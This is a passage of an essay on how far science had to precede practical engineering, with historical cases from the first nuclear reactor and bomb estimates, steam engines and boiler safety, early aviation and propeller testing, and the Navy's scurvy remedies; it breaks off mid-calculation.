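Physicists got their warning by counting neutrons. Suppose that a source, such as radium mixed with beryllium, adds 1,000 neutrons per generation to an assembly in which *k* is 0.5. Those 1,000 produce 500 in the next generation, then 250, and so on. New neutrons keep arriving from the source, so the total settles at 1,000 + 500 + 250 + ..., which comes to 2,000. In general, as long as *k* is below 1, the assembly multiplies the source by:

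1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

When *k* is 0.9 the multiplication is 10, and when *k* is 0.99 it is 100. A physicist with a neutron counter can therefore tell how close an assembly is to the threshold while it is still safely below it. The reciprocal of the multiplication, 1 − *k*, falls towards zero as the assembly grows, so plotting it against size shows roughly where the threshold will be.

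This is intermediate feedback, but it depended on theory. The builders needed to know that neutrons existed before they could count them, and they needed the formula to interpret a rising count. With both, they could improve a reactor much as a wine-maker improves wine, by changing something and checking whether it helped.

Fermi's group did this for more than a year. They built a series of piles, stacks of graphite blocks with uranium inside, which were all too small to sustain a chain reaction. From measurements on the first, in 1941, they calculated that *k* would be only about 0.87 even in an infinitely large pile of the same materials. Fermi therefore knew that no size would be enough, so the group looked for purer materials and better arrangements, whereas someone working by trial and error might well have built a bigger pile. In the summer of 1942, the figure for an infinitely large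 pile passed 1.

They then built the full reactor in Chicago, layer by layer, measuring the neutrons as it grew. They predicted from these measurements that it would reach the threshold at about the 57th layer, and they stopped there. On 2 December 1942 they slowly withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, and the reactor sustained a chain reaction at about half a watt.

They could approach the threshold calmly partly because, luckily, slightly less than 1% of the neutrons from fission come out late, often by several seconds. If *k* is just above 1, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for a person to push a control rod back in. Physicists in Washington had discovered the delay in 1939, and nobody could have seen it by looking at a pile.

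Theory also led the group to drop a design that would have failed. In 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, found that the uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to think that this mixture would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that the physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong. The water was absorbing too many neutrons, and with less water, the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. Szilard dropped the idea and, after some simple calculations, turned to graphite. This is a good example of Miller's claim that science rules things out. Ruling out this design was valuable because a full-sized trial would have used up tonnes of scarce uranium.

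### The natural reactors at Oklo

Uranium and water had sustained chain reactions about two billion years earlier, at Oklo in what is now Gabon. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from a mine there contained 0.717% uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720%. They traced the shortage to patches of ore where fission had used up some of the isotope, and geologists eventually identified more than a dozen natural reactors in the area.

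The mixture that failed in New York worked at Oklo because natural uranium contained more uranium-235 two billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, and at that time it made up more than 3% of natural uranium, enough for a rich seam of ore soaked in groundwater to sustain a chain reaction. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. The reaction faded when its heat drove off the water, and resumed once the rock cooled and the water returned. The reactors seem to have run on and off in this way for hundreds of thousands of years.

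A chain reaction can therefore start without anybody planning or understanding it. A reactor is more like wine in this way than people who cite the bomb tend to assume, because the fuel, the water and a mechanism that kept the power down once occurred together naturally. The conditions for a bomb never have. A nuclear explosion needs fissile material far more concentrated than the Oklo ore, and the material has to come together much faster than any geological process could bring it, or the heat will push it apart before it can explode.

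Nobody could build even a reactor by accident today, because too much of the uranium-235 in natural ore has decayed. A medieval miner could have piled uranium ore in a flooded pit all his life without starting a chain reaction.

Miller suggests that relentless trial and error would eventually have produced the bomb. This is logically possible. The main reason to doubt it is that it is hard to see why anyone would have started, let alone carried on, without knowing the physics. They would have had to separate two kinds of uranium that behave almost identically in chemical reactions, with no reason to think there were two kinds. The work would have been vastly expensive, and the metal it produced would have done nothing remarkable until there was enough of it to kill them.

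But the physics involved plenty of trial and error. Fermi bombarded one element after another to see what would happen, and Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for fission when they found it. These trials were cheap and could be done on a laboratory bench, and physicists learned something about nuclei from nearly every one, whether or not it led to a weapon.

### Where theory fell short

Frisch and Peierls's 600 grams was far too low. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the correct figure for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as about 46 kg, more than 75 times as much. Their formula was reasonable, but they overestimated how likely a fast neutron is to split a nucleus. Physicists express this likelihood as the size of the target the nucleus presents, measured in barns. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns instead of the true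 value of about 1.2, apparently influenced by a Paris experiment that had measured collisions of every kind.

James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and was now on Thomson's committee, suspected the mistake. An American measurement implied a value of only about 0.4 barns, which he thought was too low. But he also remembered Niels Bohr's argument that the target for fast neutrons should be no larger than the nucleus, or about 1.7 barns. He could use theory to decide which values to doubt, but not to find the right one, so he set up experiments in Liverpool with Frisch to measure it.

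The memorandum was still correct on the point that mattered most to the government, because an aircraft can carry 46 kg as well as 600 grams. A large overestimate could have made the bomb seem too heavy to carry. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's uranium project, gave figures for the critical mass that ranged from ten kilograms to several tons, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). When he heard about Hiroshima, he said he couldn't believe that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he had once said 50 kg. Heisenberg was one of the best theorists alive and had access to much the same published physics as Frisch and Peierls, so being good at theory evidently didn't guarantee a good estimate, though he may never have tried hard to get one.

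Much of the work at Los Alamos was therefore measurement. The staff took apart four university particle accelerators and rebuilt them there. The estimated critical masses rose and fell as results came in, and Mark Chadwick describes the scientists' moods rising and falling with them. By the spring of 1945 they had measured the main quantities quite well, but the critical mass they calculated for uranium-235 was 66 kg, still 43% too high. Their first estimate, in 1943, had been 60 kg, which was closer only because two large errors happened to cancel.

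The physicists got a better figure in 1945, once they had enough uranium to experiment with. They measured how assemblies below the threshold multiplied neutrons and extrapolated to about 51 kg, which is within 10% of the modern value. This estimate came from a measured regularity, and it was more accurate than the calculation from first principles. But without the theory, the physicists would not have had the uranium or known what to measure.

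In about 1940, physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany realised that element 94, now called plutonium, should split even more readily than uranium-235 if it could be made. Some of them probably worked this out before anyone had made it. Chemists and physicists at Berkeley first produced it at the end of 1940, and the prediction was right.

Los Alamos planned to use plutonium in the same simple type of bomb as uranium. Nagamiya reports that in April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many neutrons on its own, which would have started the reaction too early and lost most of the explosive energy. The laboratory switched to a harder design. Discovering the problem required measurements of the plutonium but not a failed bomb.

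The two weapons also needed different amounts of testing. The Americans dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test, partly because they had too little uranium to spare. They were much less sure of the new plutonium design, so they tested it first, in the Trinity explosion in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Using a new kind of weapon without a full test showed great confidence in the theory. That confidence was only that the uranium bomb would work, not that it would work efficiently, and less than 2% of its uranium split.

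### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

Some risks were too great to investigate by trial and error. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei react, the reaction could spread around the world.

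Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the first calculation. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told Horgan he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Meanwhile, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, had taken the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton never saw Bethe's calculation and remained uneasy. Bethe said that during the Trinity test he worried only that a component he had helped design would fail.

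Three Manhattan Project scientists, including Teller, set out the full argument in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose one that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that colliding nuclei were very likely to react and that the energy released would stay where it could heat the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains. Even at the temperature where the two came closest, which no bomb then under consideration could produce, losses were about 1.6 times gains.

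The real safety margin was larger than 1.6, because the scientists had deliberately overstated the danger in their calculation. They also didn't need to know exactly how nitrogen behaves, only that it could not react strongly enough to ignite the atmosphere. They still ended their report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor. Countries have since carried out about 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, some thousands of times as powerful as Trinity, and none has ignited it.

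### Castle Bravo

The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo test needed a more precise prediction and got it badly wrong. Bravo was a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The United States exploded it at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, or 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15. Bravo was the largest US nuclear test ever.

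Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that the bomb used a new kind of fuel and that scientists miscalculated the yield. The usual explanation is that they expected one ingredient of the fuel to take little part in the reaction, but it contributed a great deal. The exact reason for the miscalculation was still classified in 2014. If the usual explanation is right, the designers had a very good general theory of fusion but left out one reaction that mattered. They also used their best estimate of what the fuel would do, whereas the 1946 report considered the worst that nitrogen could do. Considering the worst case for the fuel might have revealed the missing reaction.

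The planners misjudged the fallout as well. The bomb exploded on a coral reef and threw up huge quantities of radioactive debris that came down nearby. The authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. That boundary had been drawn to keep spies away, not to protect health. One of the fishermen died that September, possibly in part from the radiation.

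Earlier tests had given some warning. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US government history, reports that instruments detected traces of radioactivity 423 miles from an 18-kiloton test in 1948. Bravo was more than 800 times as powerful. Before the first tests at Bikini, in 1946, the Navy had temporarily moved people off Rongelap and two other atolls because nobody knew how far the contamination would travel. When Bravo exploded in 1954, the people of Rongelap, about 110 miles away, were at home. The authorities took two days to evacuate them, and by then the fallout had come down on the atoll.

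## Steam engines and aeroplanes: how much science came first

The steam engine is older than thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, and people flew aeroplanes before most engineers had a usable theory of lift. Both are standard examples of practice preceding theory, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has cited them in defence of his field. The dates are roughly right, but the builders of both machines drew on other science, so neither case is as close to wine-making as it first looks.

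### How Newcomen's engine used the weight of the air

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Atmospheric pressure, rather than steam, pushed the piston.

The idea that air could push anything so hard was less than 70 years old. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury, upended it in a dish, and saw the mercury settle at about 76 centimetres, with an empty space above it. He concluded that the weight of the atmosphere on the dish was holding the column up. Otto von Guericke then invented an air pump and used it in the 1650s to empty a pair of copper hemispheres, which two teams of horses could not pull apart. He also let the air push a piston into an emptied cylinder, and the piston dragged along a group of men holding a rope attached to it. In England, Robert Boyle measured how the pressure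 of air changes with its volume. Denis Papin, who had worked with Boyle, published a description in 1690 of a small device in which steam raised a piston and the air pushed it back down as the steam cooled.

Newcomen's engine did the same thing on a large scale. Steam from a boiler filled the cylinder while the weight of the pump rods, hanging from the other end of a rocking beam, pulled the piston up. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam. Steam takes up about 1,700 times as much space as the same weight of water, so condensing it left a partial vacuum. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the pump rods.

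Air presses on every square inch with a force of about 14.7 pounds. The Dudley engine's piston was about 21 inches across, with an area of 346 square inches, so a perfect vacuum would have given a force of:

346 × 14.7 ≈ 5,100 pounds

The real vacuum was poor, and engines of this kind got perhaps half of the ideal figure.

Nobody knows how much of the science Newcomen had read. He may not have needed to read any, because in 1698 Thomas Savery had patented a pump that worked by condensing steam, and he had advertised it widely. Part of Newcomen's design seems to have come from an accident. According to an early account, he was cooling the cylinder from the outside until cold water leaked in, and the piston came down so violently that it broke the apparatus.

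Someone might have got this far without Torricelli, by noticing that the lid of a hot jar sticks as the jar cools. But people had known since antiquity that steam could move things, and the first known useful steam engines came only in the decades after scientists discovered air pressure. This timing only suggests that the science helped, since mines were also getting deeper and metalwork was improving. Still, people understood much more about why Newcomen's engine worked than early winemakers did about wine, even though nobody yet had a theory of heat.

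### Getting more work out of the coal

Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) contains many of the early figures. The last column below is a rough conversion based on 40 kilograms of coal per bushel.

| Engines | Date | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
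|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, average of fifteen at Newcastle | 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton | 1770s | 9.5 | 1% |
| Watt's engines in Cornwall, average of seventeen | 1793 | 19.6 | 2% |
| Best Cornish engine, one-day trial | 1835 | 125 | 13% |

John Smeaton, the engineer who worked out the 1769 average, improved the engine without adding any new principle. He built a small engine to experiment on, changed one thing at a time over more than a hundred trials, and drew up a table of the best proportions. Pole puts the resulting gain at 40 or 50 per cent.

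In the winter of 1763–64, James Watt was repairing a model Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow and noticed that it ran out of steam after a few strokes. He measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times as much as the cylinder could hold. The jet of cold water used to condense the steam also chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam condensed while warming it up. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

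Watt's colleague Joseph Black had recently discovered latent heat, the heat that boiling water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. Watt said that he had come across the effect himself and that Black had then explained it to him. He denied that the separate condenser was an application of Black's theory, though people often describe it that way. Whether or not it was, Watt measured heat carefully and correctly understood where it was going, so he had much more than know-how. Pole reports that Smeaton later judged Watt's engines to do twice the duty (work per unit of coal) of his own.

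Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners according to the coal they saved, so both sides had a reason to measure duty. The partners set the standard for the old engines at about 7 million, which left out Smeaton's improvements, and this later became a grievance. In 1811, after Watt's patent had expired, a group of Cornish mine owners began paying for monthly reports on the duty of each engine. Anyone could see which engine did best and copy it. Engineers raised the steam pressure and shut off the supply early in each stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder did the rest of the work by expanding. By the mid-1840s the average duty was above 60 million, more than ten times Smeaton's figure for Newcastle.

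The Cornish engineers improved their engines without a correct theory of heat, when many scientists still thought heat was a fluid. They could measure whether each change had helped, and they shared the measurements. This episode doesn't fit well with Mokyr's view that techniques stall when people don't know why they work.

### What thermodynamics added

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, complained in 1824 that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood". Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, quote him as though he were talking about neural networks. Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work that an engine can get from heat. He concluded that there is, and that it depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In the form that William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Rudolf Clausius made possible in the 1850s, the limit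 is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 K) and condenses it at 40°C (313 K) can turn at most 16% of the heat into work. With steam at 150°C (423 K), the limit rises to 26%. High-pressure steam is hotter, which explains why it had served the Cornish engineers so well. Inventors had also spent a lot of effort trying to replace steam with alcohol vapour or air, but this could not raise the limit, which depends only on the two temperatures.

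Roberts and Yaida credit thermodynamics with "tremendous improvements" in the efficiency of steam power. That seems too generous for the period before 1850. Hardly anyone read Carnot's book when it came out, and the Cornish engineers made their gains without it. The theory did more for later machines. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's limit and designed an engine to compress air until it was hot enough to ignite the fuel. He had to abandon his original cycle as impractical, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of the fuel's energy into work, twice the share that the best Cornish engine did.

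### Exploding boilers

High-pressure steam made engines smaller and more efficient but their boilers much more dangerous. American river steamboat builders adopted it early because it allowed engines to be cheap and light. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that about 3,270 people died in boiler explosions in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

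Steamboat crews knew that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, but they didn't know why. Most explosions happened at or near a landing. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire heated the exposed iron until it weakened. A popular theory at the time was that the boiler split the water into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded.

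In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. In response, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments on boilers, blowing some up in a quarry. The team showed that water does not split into hydrogen and oxygen in a boiler, and that a boiler can explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, which disproved the belief that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

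These results had little effect at first. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Langlois and colleagues find that the law did not noticeably reduce explosions.

The US Congress's steamboat act of August 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test the boilers of every passenger steamer each year by filling them with water at more than the highest pressure allowed in use. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times that limit. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without exploding. For a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, the working limit was 110 pounds per square inch and the test pressure 165. The stress in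 the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness, so at the working limit it was:

110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch

That is roughly a fifth of what good wrought-iron plate could bear, though the riveted seams were weaker. The act also required a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving, and plugs of soft alloy that would melt and release steam if the boiler got too hot. Inspectors could put one of the safety valves out of the crew's reach.

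Explosions then became much rarer. The yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers average about 8 explosions per billion person-miles in 1848–52 and 2.4 in 1853–57. But they point out that the rate had been about 44 in the late 1820s, so most of the improvement came before the act. Builders had been making better parts, including the "doctor", a separate pump that kept the boiler full while the boat was stopped. Langlois and colleagues estimate that the risk to a traveller from boilers was of the same order as the risk of driving in much of the 20th century.

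The risk per mile fell, but traffic grew about fortyfold, and the same figures imply that explosions killed around 30 people on those rivers in 1825 and around 240 in 1852. The lower risk per mile would not have comforted many people at the time. Engineers had been building high-pressure engines for half a century before anyone had them under reasonable control.

It is less clear how much of that control depended on theory. A pressure test shows whether a boiler is strong enough without showing why boilers explode. But a lack of knowledge had hindered earlier attempts at regulation. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824, but they had little time and almost no information about engines and boilers, and the proposal died. The Franklin Institute's experiments probably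 helped most by ruling out false explanations, since an owner who blamed hydrogen had less reason to buy a better pump. Crews also did not welcome every new device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the controversy over the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced after the 1852 act. The basic findings had been in print for about 16 years by then, so lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle to safety.

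### The Wright brothers' numbers

Smeaton also studied windmills, and in 1759 he published a paper on the force of moving air and water. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, other people used the paper to derive a number that became known as Smeaton's coefficient. The number was wrong, but it was still in use when Wilbur and Orville Wright began designing gliders in 1900.

NASA gives the equation they used to predict lift:

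L = k × V² × A × c

*L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the speed of the air in miles per hour, and *A* the area of the wing in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, is the force on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, *c*, is the ratio of the lift of a particular wing, at a particular angle, to the force on a flat plate of the same area. The equation describes a pattern found by measurement, so someone could use it to choose the size of a wing without knowing why wings produce lift.

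Published values of *k* ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. The Wrights chose 0.005 because it was the value used by Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer whose table of lift coefficients they were using. They designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of 5 degrees. When they flew it as a kite, it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle. They worked out from their kite and glider flights that *k* should be about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326.

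Lift is proportional to *k*, so the old value overstated it by about half:

0.005 ÷ 0.0033 ≈ 1.5

With the better value, the predicted lift falls from 250 pounds to 165. To make up the difference, the Wrights would have needed wings 50% larger or a wind of about 18.5 miles an hour, since lift grows with the square of the speed.

But NASA reports that the glider produced only a third of the predicted lift, or roughly 83 pounds. The new coefficient therefore still left a factor of two unexplained, and the brothers began to doubt Lilienthal's table as well. They mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that their forces would balance if the table was right. They then attached the wheel to the handlebars of another bicycle and rode through Dayton. The wheel turned, which indicated an error in the table, but the test was too crude to show how large it was.

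That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end. They made between one and two hundred small wings from sheet steel, tried them all quickly, and then tested about 30 in detail, changing one feature at a time. Their balance compared the lift of each wing with the force on flat plates in the same wind. This gave them *c* without *k*, so an error in one number could no longer hide an error in the other.

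Lilienthal's table turned out to be right for the wings he had tested, but it didn't apply to the Wrights' wings, which had a very different shape. This is a common problem with measured regularities, because a table doesn't show where it stops being reliable. The brothers used their own data to design the 1902 glider, which overcame the earlier problems, and later the propellers of their first powered aeroplane.

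### Langley's failure

Samuel Langley had more money and far better scientific credentials than the Wrights. He was an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and the War Department gave him $50,000 to build an aeroplane. In 1891 he published his own measurement of the flat-plate coefficient, which was close to the value the Wrights reached ten years later. In 1896 his unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile.

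Langley then built a version about four times as long, with a petrol engine and a pilot. If every dimension of an aeroplane grows fourfold, its wing area grows 16-fold but its weight grows 64-fold, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times as much. His builders had to save weight wherever they could, and the frame was probably too weak. The machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. The Wrights made their first powered flights nine days later.

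Neither Langley nor the Wright brothers had a theory of lift, and he relied on experiments as much as they did, so the popular story of practical men beating a scientist is misleading. Unlike Langley, the brothers tested the wings and the controls separately and learned to fly gliders before they added an engine, so they could find most of their mistakes one at a time. Langley's pilot had never flown anything, and each trial risked the whole machine. *Building a Research Establishment*, a history of American aeronautics, describes the Wrights' work as a programme of engineering research and rejects the idea that they were either ingenious tinkerers or scientific discoverers.

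### When the theory of lift arrived

The first sound theory of lift slightly predates powered flight. In 1902 the German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta, prompted by Lilienthal's glides, published a way to calculate the lift on a curved plate. The Wrights didn't use it, and it had no influence on the first aeroplanes. Nikolai Joukowski, in Moscow, published the general result in 1906:

lift per unit of wingspan = ρ × V × Γ

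Here ρ is the density of the air, *V* is its speed, and Γ is the circulation, which measures how much faster the air moves over the top of the wing than underneath. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl described the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to a surface, where friction matters. In 1918 and 1919 he published a theory of how air spilling around the wingtips changes the lift and drag, which helps explain why Lilienthal's table didn't carry over to wings of another shape. By then, tens of thousands of aeroplanes had flown in the First World War.

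Engineers still had to check the theory against experiments. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes a case from his own work as an aeronautical engineer. In 1946 a new theory of supersonic flight predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part was nearer the front. Vincenti's group tested two such wings in a supersonic wind tunnel, and the one with its thickest part nearer the front had more drag.

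The theory had left out friction. To find out whether friction was the cause, the group coated the wings with a glycerin mixture, which dries faster where the air next to the surface is turbulent. On the wing that was better in theory, the flow was smooth over only about a quarter of the area, compared with three quarters on the other wing. Turbulent air causes more friction, which had cancelled the predicted benefit.

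### Testing propellers by parameter variation

Vincenti's best-known study is about propellers, which are in effect rotating wings. In 1916 there were several theories of how propellers worked, but none was accurate enough for designers to choose the best shape for a particular aeroplane. William Durand and Everett Lesley, of Stanford University, therefore measured the performance of many different propellers. Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, reports that they tested 125 over ten years. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, paid for the work under a $4,000 contract.

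Vincenti calls Durand and Lesley's method parameter variation. The engineer lists the features that define a device and the conditions it works in, changes them systematically, and measures the performance each time. Durand and Lesley varied the twist and shape of the blades, the speed of the air and the speed of rotation. Their results formed a catalogue that designers could use to match a propeller to an engine and an airframe. At about the same time, NACA published *The General Theory of Blade Screws*, which promised "an exact quantitative analysis" of propellers, but engineers went on using the catalogue for many years.

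The method is much older than its name. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces it back to Greek engineers who tried different dimensions for their catapults. Smeaton and the Wrights also used it. Engineers can use the method without being able to explain the results, but they need some knowledge of what to vary.

It also requires a way to get from models to full-sized machines. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, began with 48 models, designed for a tunnel that suited propellers about three feet across, and discussed how far the results would apply to larger ones. For propellers of the same shape, the key quantity is:

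V/(nD)

*V* is the speed of the air, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. If two propellers have the same value of *V*/(*nD*), the air meets their blades at the same angles. A nine-foot propeller turning 25 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 100 miles an hour, or 147 feet per second, has a value of 147/(25 × 9), or about 0.65. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has the same value if it turns 30 times a second. This rule comes from geometry and basic mechanics, and without it the engineers would have had to build and fly every propeller at full size.

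The rule is only approximate. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, Durand and Lesley (1926) flew five full-sized propellers and found that their efficiencies were close to those of the models, but their thrust and the power they absorbed were 6 to 10 per cent higher than predicted from the models. The predictions were still accurate enough to be useful to a designer.

Fred Weick, a young engineer who had learned the method from the propeller tests, used it at NACA's Langley laboratory to study cowlings, the metal covers that fit around an engine. Designers normally left the cylinders of an air-cooled engine sticking out into the wind because they expected a cover to make the engine overheat. Weick's team tested ten arrangements, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one that nobody expected to work. The enclosed engine did overheat at first, but after the team adjusted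 the openings and added baffles to guide the air, it cooled well and drag fell sharply. In flight tests, the new cowling raised one aeroplane's top speed from 118 to 137 miles an hour.

The cowling made no difference to the speed of a three-engined Fokker when the team fitted it to the two engines under the wings. So Weick's group ran a second set of tests, on models with the engine in 21 positions, and found that the engine worked best directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead. Most American airliners and bombers soon had their engines in roughly that position.

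The method stopped working between 1931 and 1934, when the laboratory ran more and more tests and the results contradicted each other in ways nobody there could explain. According to Hansen, Theodore Theodorsen, a physicist and engineer who led a small research group at Langley, got the work moving again. Theodorsen had already warned in a 1931 report that experiments without theory can take a field only so far. He suspected that the blunt shape behind the engine was causing the odd drag readings, and he proposed measuring the air pressure inside and outside the cowling. Earlier tests had recorded mainly overall drag and engine temperature.

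Theodorsen's team still tested dozens of combinations of parts, but they could now calculate the airflow in each. They found that the early cowlings had cooled the engine only by letting far too much air through, which added drag. Designs with tighter baffles and smaller exits had much less drag. Progress had stalled, as Mokyr would expect, but it resumed after about three years because the laboratory by then employed someone who knew the theory.

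## Scurvy and cassava: techniques that work without an explanation

The engineers at Langley knew their cowling tests had gone wrong because the results contradicted each other, but a technique can also stop working without anyone noticing. By 1800 the Royal Navy could reliably prevent scurvy with fruit, but about 60 years later it switched to a different fruit and lost that protection.

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell and turn purple, the teeth loosen, the legs blacken, and eventually the patient dies. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but people have to eat it. Maciej Cegłowski explains in an essay on the blog Idle Words (2010) that nearly all fresh plants and meat contain some, but light, heat, air and copper destroy it. Sailors living on salt meat and biscuit therefore got almost none.

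Some captains had found a cure long before anyone tested it. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) describes four ships that left England for the East in 1600. The crew of one had lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, while 105 men on the other three died of scurvy. But people also recommended dozens of other remedies, and lemon juice did not stand out.

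### Lind's trial

In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, compared six remedies. He took twelve sailors with scurvy, whose cases were as similar as he could find, kept them in the same part of the ship and gave them the same basic diet. He then treated them in pairs for a fortnight. Lind, in *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of his 1753 treatise, reports what happened:

| Daily treatment | Result |
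|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon, until the fruit ran out after six days | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Some improvement |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), 25 drops three times | Cleaner mouths from gargling, but no other benefit |
| Vinegar, two spoonfuls three times | No remarkable change |
| Half a pint of sea water | No remarkable change |
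| A paste of garlic, mustard seed, myrrh and other ingredients, three times | No remarkable change |

Some historians suspect that Lind made the trial up, because his patients are missing from the ship's sick list, according to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?* If the trial took place, he was lucky in his choice of remedies. Hughes (1975), in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, points out that Lind had no theory to guide him. If he had picked six remedies from a popular manual by John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, all twelve men might have recovered and he would have learned very little.

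Fresh fruit doesn't keep on a long voyage, so Lind recommended a syrup called "rob". He made it by heating the juice for several hours in a bowl set in nearly boiling water, and wrote that it would keep its virtues for years. Hughes followed the recipe and found that the heating destroyed half the vitamin C. After four weeks in storage, 87% was gone. Lind believed scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, and nothing in that theory suggested heat would matter.

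The rob disappointed the people who tried it, including the explorer James Cook. Cook preferred malt wort, an infusion of malt that the physician David Macbride had promoted on the theory that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction. Cook's crews had hardly any scurvy, but the probable reason is that he collected fresh vegetables wherever he landed. Ulrich Tröhler concludes in his history for the James Lind Library that Cook's praise of malt helped delay the adoption of lemon juice.

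Chick reports that HMS *Suffolk* sailed to Madras in 1794 with lemon juice in the daily grog, and after 23 weeks nobody had scurvy. In 1795 the Admiralty agreed to supply the juice across the Navy, and the usual ration was an ounce a day after the first two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810.

### From lemons to limes

In about 1860 the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British plantations. People already called the juice of both "lime juice", so the switch seemed minor. Many also believed that the acid in lemons prevented scurvy, and limes are more acidic.

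Lind's trial had already given some reason to doubt this, since neither sulphuric acid nor vinegar cured anyone. But the naval physician Thomas Trotter had reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800) that citric acid crystals worked as well as fresh fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so his patients were presumably getting it from something else.

Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as good as fresh lemon juice at preventing scurvy. Hughes gives lemons about 45 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 grams, and says that 5 to 10 milligrams a day may be enough to prevent the disease. An ounce is about 28 grams, so the daily ration would have supplied roughly:

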